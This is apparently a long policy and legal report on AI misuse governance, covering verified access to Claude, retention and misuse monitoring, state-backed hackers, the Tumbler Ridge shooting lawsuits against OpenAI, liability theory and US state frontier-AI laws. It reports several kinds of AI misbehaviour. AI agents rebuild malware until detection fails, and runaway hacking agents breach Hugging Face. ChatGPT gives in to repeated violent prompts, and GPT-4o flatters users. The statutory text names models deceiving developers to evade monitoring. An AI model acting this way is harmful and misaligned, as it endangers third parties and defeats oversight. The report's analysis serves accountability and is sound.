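Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and those in the top two tiers must confirm that they run background checks. Even approved users may not use Claude for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or physical damage. A firm needs separate permission to use its access for client work. Members generally get fewer refusals in return for closer monitoring, and most must let Anthropic retain their data.

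As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, a harmful request and an innocent one can be identical, so better classifiers alone cannot separate criminals from hired testers. A passport or company registration provides at least some evidence from outside the conversation.

But identity checks cannot show what someone intends to do. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted report from a recent job. A patient intelligence agency could probably set up a company that meets those conditions, though the checks would still slow it down and give investigators a name to start from.

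A thief can also use an honest customer's account. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic now requires members of its programme to replace such keys at least every seven days, which would have limited the criminals to a week at most. From 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access.

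Defenders need to apply for Defense Access before they are attacked, because two days is a long wait for a company with an intruder in its network. In July, Hugging Face found that commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, which is the kind of work Defense Access covers.

### Customers who do not want their data kept

Banks, hospitals and law firms often insist on zero data retention, under which the developer deletes each request and reply after processing them. This helps protect confidential information if someone breaks into the developer's systems, but it removes the history needed for account-level monitoring. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety checks for these customers are applied to each interaction separately, although some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions.

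Anthropic responded by limiting zero retention. Since 9 June 2026 it has kept requests to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors, along with the replies, for 30 days, even when customers use the models through another company's cloud. Thirty days would probably be long enough for a campaign like GTG-1002's, because Anthropic noticed that group within two weeks. A more patient group that sent one suspicious request a week would have only four or five in the records at any time.

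Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, by default, no employee can read this material. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation if, for example, the automated systems have flagged it, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data.

Many businesses still disliked the rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that it overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated. Forrester also objected that Anthropic decides what counts as acceptable risk for its customers without any real public governance. The complaint is fair, since a hospital may accept that someone has to watch for hackers and still want a say in who reads its patients' records.

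Both developers are now trying, in different ways, to detect patterns of misuse without letting their staff read the conversations. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* adds that OpenAI's staff cannot see the underlying content.

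Anthropic's version leaves the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic's automated systems will analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer's staff for review. The company designed this with more than 100 customers, including large American banks, and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal work. For some customers, Anthropic is temporarily giving up the records it says it needs to catch the most sophisticated misuse. Its real-time classifiers still cover those customers.

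The base-rate problem makes both designs harder to run well. If most flags are false, someone has to read the conversations to find the real ones, and a signal alone may not be enough. Anthropic's system keeps a human reviewer, but one on the customer's staff. This should work well for stolen keys, since a customer such as a bank would want a thief out of its account. It works badly if the customer is misbehaving, because Anthropic's warning then goes to the culprit. A bank's reviewers also cannot see whether the same intruder is using another company's account.

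### Attackers who go elsewhere

Anthropic can only see what people do with Claude. A banned group can open an account with another developer, which is why Anthropic shares its indicators with rivals. The group can also download an open-weight model, whose use no developer monitors.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for Chinese state hackers to use an American company's model, since they could have built something privately and Anthropic was likely to catch them. She suspected that they wanted publicity, to show Washington what they could do. Graham suggested more simply that they used Claude because it was good at coding and at working by itself. Graham's explanation seems more likely, since the group worked hard to hide where its traffic came from.

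Graham also told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the hackers' dependence on an American model was an enormous advantage because it let Anthropic detect them. He argued that if the United States relaxed its controls on advanced chips, Chinese developers could build equally good models and "we simply won't see the attacks coming." Anthropic has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, but the reasoning is sound, because monitoring is most useful when the monitored models are clearly better than those attackers can run privately. By July 2026, AISI estimated that lead in cybersecurity at only four to seven months.

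Anthropic might have kept this group away from Claude Code by selling it only to verified organisations. The hackers would then have needed a front company, a stolen account or a weaker model. But this restriction would also have shut out many ordinary programmers. Anthropic's later arrangement is a reasonable compromise. It sells Fable to everyone but blocks the most dangerous hacking work, and it offers Mythos to people it has checked.

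### What outsiders could check

Many security professionals were unimpressed by the November report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise and described only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. The Stack quoted a consultant who rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the results were.

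Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. Secrecy has some value, because publishing the indicators would also show the hackers what gave them away. But private sharing leaves out any organisation without an agreement, which probably includes most small companies. It also leaves the public unable to test Anthropic's claims about who the attackers were and how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic made at least one mistake in its summary of the campaign, first stating that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

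Anthropic's September 2026 report gives outsiders more information they can check. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage and to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic named the malware, included indicators of compromise and pointed to a Microsoft report from July on the same method of attack. Readers can therefore compare at least part of the account with Microsoft's own evidence of the attacks.

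The report also describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. After breaking into one software provider, they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concluded that the approach it had seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, including individuals. If so, investigators can no longer assume that a large, complicated operation has a government behind it.

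An earlier Anthropic study covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. The study covered only users Anthropic caught, and those who escaped detection may have behaved differently.

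OpenAI and Google publish threat reports too. At the same hearing as Graham, Google's Royal Hansen said government-backed hackers had mostly used AI for research, troubleshooting and writing. In 2025, he said, Google began to find malware that calls on a language model while running, for example to write new malicious code or disguise itself. When such malware uses a commercial model, the model's developer may be able to disable part of the malware by cancelling the account it uses. That would not work on malware that uses a downloaded model.

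None of these reports can show how much misuse a developer misses, because they cover only misuse it detected. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable ones it found. An outside evaluator could roughly estimate how much is missed by opening 100 test accounts, using them to stage harmless imitations of known attacks, and measuring how many the developer bans and how quickly. The developer's investigators would have to be unaware of the test, and the evaluator would also need accounts that imitate legitimate security work, to measure how many are banned by mistake.

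## Tumbler Ridge: a banned account, no call to the police, and the lawsuits

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada who had been writing about gun violence, but decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026 that user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and younger half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. Survivors, bereaved families and the provincial government are now suing OpenAI, and their cases will test what a developer owes people hurt by its users.

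### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

An automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. They banned it but did not tell the police, because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described this decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026).

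Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the Canadian police. Edelson is the law firm representing the families, so it has an interest in this account, but Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) also reports that members of the safety team urged a call. OpenAI defended itself at the time by saying that referring people to the police too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced.

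The two sides disagree about who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that the investigators found a credible threat to real people and that the public relations team, under Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and said that the investigators report to Kwon himself. The plaintiffs make the allegation "on information and belief", which means they believe it but cannot yet prove it. Who made the decision matters because a jury would probably forgive an honest misjudgement by specialists more easily than a decision to protect the company's image.

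OpenAI tried to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December and allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on weapons and explosives. The court published the logs five days later. *Mass Murderer's Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the shooter told ChatGPT in December 2024 that she wanted to carry out a "historical" shooting, and that she acted out violent scenes with it at length. ChatGPT often refused at first, then complied when she sent the same prompt again. By OpenAI's count, it also encouraged her to seek help more than 500 times.

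If the reviewers in June 2025 saw the message stating a wish to commit a real attack, their decision not to call the police is much harder to defend than if they saw only violent fiction. Many people write violent fiction, and the reviewers did not know what would happen later.

She soon opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name. The company had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. The plaintiffs point out that OpenAI's help page explained how to register again immediately with another email address. Even if OpenAI didn't recognise her, the system that had flagged her first account should have been scanning the new one too. OpenAI declined to answer Mother Jones' questions about the second account.

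### What OpenAI and Canada changed

In the letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so it could refer a user who had not mentioned a target, a method and a time. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, the company would have referred the account it banned in June. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

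O'Leary said this work with experts had begun "several months ago", which suggests it started before the shooting. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. If OpenAI adopted the looser criteria in, say, the autumn of 2025, it could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned. Human reviewers had already read those conversations, so a second look would have taken little effort, and it might have led to a call to the police before the shooting.

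Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa in February and threatened to legislate if the company did not change its practices. In June the government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026). According to its summary, the bill would require chatbot operators to reduce the risk of harmful content, take "measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations" and submit a safety plan to a new regulator. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues to future regulations. The bill is not yet law, and a House of Commons committee began hearings on it in November.

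British Columbia wanted more than this, and in September Niki Sharma, then its attorney general, asked for changes to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks the changes are unnecessary. He told The Canadian Press that existing offences and C-34 would together be enough for prosecutors (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). The bill would also help people who sue, because it would establish legal duties that a court could hold a company to.

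### Should a developer have to call the police?

Canadian privacy law lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens somebody's life. OpenAI could therefore have called the police, but no law required it to. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the case shows the danger of leaving such decisions to companies, which see evidence that nobody else has and profit from the product that produced it.

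OpenAI's old threshold required a threat to be imminent. An attack eight months away is not imminent, so such a rule excludes most early warnings, which give the police, a doctor or a school the most time to help.

The case against a duty to report mostly concerns users who pose no threat but would be reported to the police anyway. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that making chatbot companies liable for failing to report private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. An op-ed in the Epoch Times makes a similar argument about Bill C-34, that a cautious company will report anything doubtful if its duties are vague and the penalties can reach 3% of global revenue.

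As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a developer refers 5,000 users to the police each year, and five of them would otherwise have carried out an attack. The other 4,995, or 99.9%, would have hurt nobody. If the police prevent one of the five attacks, it takes 5,000 visits to do so. Most people would probably accept that if a visit means a conversation with a trained officer. They might not if one visit in 1,000 ends with somebody seriously injured, because there would then be five serious injuries for the one attack prevented.

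Suppose fear of lawsuits raises referrals to 50,000, mostly by adding weaker cases. At four hours each, the referrals would occupy more than 100 officers full time, and the five serious cases would be harder to find. A reporting duty that is too strict can therefore protect fewer people.

Reporting may also discourage people from talking. Some people who confess violent thoughts to a chatbot would otherwise tell nobody, and a reply urging them to get help may do some good. Therapists have faced this problem for decades. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of violent patients raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided the most dangerous ones. One study of a rare crime shouldn't settle the matter, but it suggests that a duty to warn can backfire.

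A sensible duty to report would probably be narrow. It could apply when trained reviewers have read the conversation and believe the user may really attack someone, and companies could report to a specialist police unit instead of local patrol officers. American law offers a partial model, since online services must report child sexual abuse material they find but need not search for it. But a company can avoid such a duty by not looking. OpenAI would have had nothing to report in June 2025 if it had never scanned the account.

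The transparency Geist prefers would be useful under any of these rules. If developers published their thresholds and the number of people they refer, outsiders could at least see whether a company reports almost nobody or almost everybody.

### The lawsuits

The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter gravely wounded, filed the first claim in British Columbia in March. In late April, Gebala and other victims or their families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. Thirty people who were at the school joined them in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

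OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss the cases because they belong in British Columbia. It argues that they concern the province's police, schools, gun laws and mental-health care, and that the witnesses and records are there, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The argument is reasonable, but it lost some force three days later when British Columbia announced that it would sue in California. Money is probably a consideration for both sides. Canada's Supreme Court capped compensation for pain and suffering in 1978, and after inflation the cap is now a little under half a million Canadian dollars. California has no such cap for an ordinary injury.

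### Negligence step by step

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

**Duty** is the most uncertain of these for the failure to call the police. American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The main exception is for special relationships, and the plaintiffs rely on a famous case. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

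The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT in effect practised therapy without a licence, so OpenAI took on a therapist's duties. They cite Altman's remark that young people use it as a therapist. The comparison is strained, because OpenAI did not agree to treat anyone. Since 1976, California has also narrowed the therapist's duty to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. A user who talks about attacking some school or shopping mall may not have identified a victim.

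OpenAI is resisting a similar duty in another case. A plaintiff in Florida is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman had consulted ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The plaintiffs can more easily show that OpenAI owed a duty of care if ChatGPT made the attack more likely. Everyone in California has a general duty not to carelessly increase the danger to others, even without a special relationship. The plaintiffs would then have to prove that the conversations pushed the attacker towards violence, which is harder to prove than that nobody called the police.

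**Breach** depends on what a reasonable company would have done. Making one phone call is easy, but a fair assessment would consider the burden of calling about every similar user. The fact that employees wanted to call is good evidence for the plaintiffs, because it makes it hard to argue that nobody could have seen the danger. Unfortunately, it also gives other companies a reason to discourage staff from writing down such concerns.

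OpenAI has admitted that it would refer the account today, but American courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove fault by pointing to safety improvements made after an injury, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. The rule does not cover improvements made before the injury, so what a jury hears could depend on when OpenAI changed its criteria. The company would not give Global News that date.

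**Causation** requires showing that the victims would probably have escaped harm if OpenAI had acted properly. Harrison Dupré reports that police had visited the shooter's family home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily taken the family's guns. The plaintiffs' lawyers can argue that officers who already knew the household would have taken a report seriously. OpenAI can answer that earlier police interventions had not prevented the attack. In the Tarasoff case, the psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go.

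OpenAI will also argue that the shooter's own decision to kill broke the causal chain between the company's conduct and the deaths. That argument fails if a careful company should have foreseen the crime. If a court finds that OpenAI should have called the police because an attack was foreseeable, it would probably reject the argument.

**Damage** is clear for the dead and wounded. Most of the 37 claims come from people who were at the school, some of whom may have suffered only psychological harm. Courts limit claims for purely psychological harm to keep the number of possible plaintiffs manageable, but people inside a building during a shooting have one of the stronger cases.

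The families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack, which is much harder to prove than negligence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against social media companies over an Islamic State attack. It held that providing a service to the public and failing to remove terrorists from it did not amount to consciously taking part in the attack.

### Is a chatbot a defective product?

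Under product liability, an injured person can recover damages by proving that a defect in the product caused the injury, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. In California, the injured person need not have bought or used the product, which matters here because the children at the school were not the ones using ChatGPT.

A design is defective in California if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Courts ask, among other things, whether a safer design was feasible.

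The logs may help the plaintiffs on that point. Harrison Dupré writes that the shooter's use of ChatGPT fell significantly in late 2025, after OpenAI added new guardrails and began phasing out GPT-4o, a model notorious for flattering its users. This suggests that OpenAI could have built something less absorbing for her earlier. The decline also helps OpenAI on causation, because she carried out the attack months after her use fell. Her access to guns would have been the same whatever OpenAI decided about releasing or withdrawing GPT-4o, though a different decision might have changed her conversations considerably.

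A product can also be defective because the manufacturer failed to warn of dangers it knew about or should have discovered. Florida's attorney general made this argument in June, in the first suit by an American state against OpenAI. The suit accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, when it should have warned them of the dangers. The argument fits cases in which the user was the victim. It fits Tumbler Ridge less well, because an on-screen warning would hardly have deterred someone already fantasising about murder, though a warning to parents might have helped.

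Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued after trusting an encyclopaedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. A claim about a particular sentence ChatGPT wrote looks like a claim about a book, but a claim about how it remembers users, keeps them talking or gives in to repeated requests looks more like one about a tool.

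### Free speech and Section 230

Developers can also argue that the American constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. Violent stories are lawful, and a bookshop is not liable when a reader imitates a thriller. But free speech is not a complete defence for helping someone commit a crime. In 1997 a federal appeals court let a suit proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. The defence is also largely irrelevant to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim concerns what the company did with its knowledge.

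Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people usually cannot sue a social network over another user's post. ChatGPT's replies are different because OpenAI's model generates them. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not cover generative AI.

OpenAI could still argue that the shooter supplied the violent ideas and ChatGPT only developed them. Even if a court accepted this argument, Section 230 might not block the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police. In 2016 the appeals court that covers California allowed a woman to sue a website for failing to warn her that two men were using it to find victims, because she was not asking the site to remove or edit anything.

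### Garcia and Raine

Two earlier cases, both about teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, give some idea of how courts treat these arguments.

| | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | *Raine v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Federal court in Florida, October 2024 | State court in San Francisco, August 2025 |
| Who died | Sewell Setzer, 14 | Adam Raine, 16 |
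| Other defendants | The company's founders and Google | Sam Altman |
| Main defences | Free speech; the app is not a product | Adam broke the terms of use; ChatGPT pointed him to help over 100 times; Section 230 |
| Ruling | In May 2025 the judge let most claims proceed | None on the merits by the end of 2025 |
| Result | Confidential settlement, announced in January 2026 | No settlement by the end of 2025 |

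In *Garcia*, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This is roughly the distinction between the mushroom book and the chart. The ruling encouraged later plaintiffs, but it only allowed the case to continue. The case then settled, so no jury weighed the evidence, no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and judges in California are free to disagree.

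*Raine* is closer to Tumbler Ridge because it also depends on what OpenAI's systems had detected. Adam's parents say the company's automated monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. Later in 2025 they also accused OpenAI of deliberately weakening its rules on discussing suicide before Adam died. If they can prove this, they would have a claim for punitive damages.

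OpenAI's count of the times ChatGPT recommended help appears in both disputes and is relevant evidence. But a safeguard that is triggered 100 or 500 times without changing anything may also show that the company needed a different response, such as ending the conversation or involving a person. Causation is simpler in *Raine* and *Garcia* than in Tumbler Ridge because nobody else's crime came between the chatbot and the death. But the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can say that OpenAI staff had read the conversations and debated what to do.

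The suits seem to have led to product changes before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the *Raine* filing, and Character Technologies stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in November 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI was facing more than 50 suits over harm to consumers, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

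### Suing over an attack that nobody intended

A claim by Hugging Face over the July intrusion would raise almost the opposite problems. No human attacker came between OpenAI and the victim, but no one at OpenAI wanted the attack, which makes hacking laws hard to apply. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access without permission. A court would have to treat the agents' intentions as OpenAI's, and courts have little experience of doing this with software.

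Hugging Face would do better to claim negligence. It could argue that anyone who runs hacking tests with the usual classifiers switched off owes a duty of care to the companies that a runaway agent might reach. As evidence of breach, it could cite the alerts in May and June, the monitors that OpenAI had but did not use, and OpenAI's statement that early signals should have led to a faster response. OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents caused the harm autonomously, because AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars developers from using that defense.

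Damage would be the difficult part to prove. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack, replace credentials and repair its systems, but nobody was hurt and it found no tampering with its public models. In negligence cases, courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses when there is no injury, property damage or contract between the parties. A company might persuade a judge that agents taking over its servers counts as property damage, but the award would probably be small compared with OpenAI's revenue.

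Strict liability would make such a claim easier. People who blast rock or store large quantities of explosives must pay for the damage they cause, however careful they were, because the activity is dangerous even when done well. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the development of some advanced AI systems the same way. Hugging Face would not need to prove that anybody ignored an alarm. A judge might hesitate to apply strict liability to all AI development, but it is easier to accept for running hundreds of hacking agents without their usual restrictions.

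### Harms too large for a company to pay

Even perfect liability rules would deter too little if the possible harm were greater than the company's assets. Suppose a developer's activities carry a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is

1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

If the company can pay at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, the loss it expects to bear is only

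1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.

The other $900 million falls on the victims. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk at a cost of $300 million a year. It would be worth buying because it would save society $500 million, but a company that cared only about money would refuse because its own share of the savings would be only $50 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but the threat of a lawsuit provides only a tenth of the incentive it should.

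One reply is to make developers buy insurance. If the law required cover for $500 billion of harm, a fair premium for this risk would be about $500 million a year, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the company and charge it less for being careful. Halving the risk would then save the company about $250 million a year in premiums, less than the measure's $300 million cost. The required cover would have to exceed $600 billion before the company would choose to pay for the measure.

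No insurer sells anything like that. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, or 1.6% of the harm in this example. In late 2025 some American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Compulsory insurance would therefore help most with accidents costing millions or a few billion dollars, because insurers could gather enough experience of them to set sensible prices. For larger accidents, the government would have to provide the cover and charge for it.

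Because a company cannot pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases it can pay for, such as near misses that revealed the same danger. If ten such incidents a year led to successful lawsuits, courts could close the $900 million gap by adding $90 million to each award. The proposal is meant for incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, where the damage was modest but the behaviour was alarming.

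American law currently makes this difficult. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If Hugging Face's losses were $2 million, an extra $90 million would be 45 times as much. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and honest experts could easily differ by a factor of 100. Still, Weil's idea has the advantage of acting while the company, the victims and the courts all exist, which might not be true after a catastrophe.

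### Proposals to widen or limit liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let Americans sue AI developers under federal product liability law for defective design or failure to warn. It would remove much of the doubt about whether a chatbot is a product. A European Union directive, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026, already treats software, including AI, as a product and makes it easier for injured people to obtain evidence from companies. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so it would help a bereaved parent but not a company like Hugging Face. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

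Other proposals would protect developers who meet certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish technical information about the model. California's SB 813 proposed some legal protection for developers certified by an approved private body. The attraction is that a company would know in advance what it has to do and would have a strong reason to accept outside scrutiny.

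Such a shield could keep protecting a developer after the audit behind it is out of date. METR's reviews at Anthropic went out of date within months and left out whole areas, including the contractors' platforms. If a certificate based on a review like these had protected OpenAI in June 2025, the families in Tumbler Ridge might have no case, even though no certifier had looked at how the company decides when to call the police. A safer version would protect a developer only for the practices an auditor examined, and only until the developer changes them.

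## State laws and the White House accord: who must report, and who must be audited

The courts will decide whether OpenAI was careful enough only after people have died. Laws in California, New York and Illinois apply earlier, requiring developers to publish certain information and report certain incidents. Illinois will also require the largest developers to hire outside auditors from 2028. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House, voluntarily promising some of the same measures.

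None of the three state laws would have required Anthropic to report the break-ins it found in July 2026. The White House accord describes that kind of incident much better than the laws do, but nobody can enforce it.

### Three states with almost the same law

California was the first state to act. Its earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in shutdown mechanisms, test models before launch, and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure instead. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties: publish a safety framework, publish a report before offering a new model to others,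 send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents.

New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act. An early version would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops this ban and is much closer to California's law. Illinois passed the third law, SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

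The laws cover anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations per second would take about three years to reach that total. The laws put heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

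A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what precautions it takes, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally. The company must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any important change within 30 days, with reasons. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

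In all three states, the developer can publish its report on the day of release. Officials get no waiting period to read it and no power to stop the release.

In the New York and Illinois texts, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under that definition, Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview when it gave the model to a few dozen partners. A restricted release like that therefore requires a report, although sending a model to a vendor for testing does not.

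The table gives the main differences.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
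| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| First official summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

Only the state attorneys general can seek these fines. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly prevent private citizens from suing over violations. California does not expressly prevent such suits, and it lets employees sue if a company punishes them for reporting a danger.

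Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the main penalty sections in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with a very capable model and little revenue would therefore have to report incidents but would not face a fine for failing to do so. Revenue is a particularly poor measure of how widely an open-weight developer's models are used, because users often pay the developer nothing.

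OpenAI supports this arrangement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company sees the three laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. One framework that satisfies three states is cheaper than three frameworks, and the laws mostly require documents the leading developers were already publishing.

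### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words. It is any of the following:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
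- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

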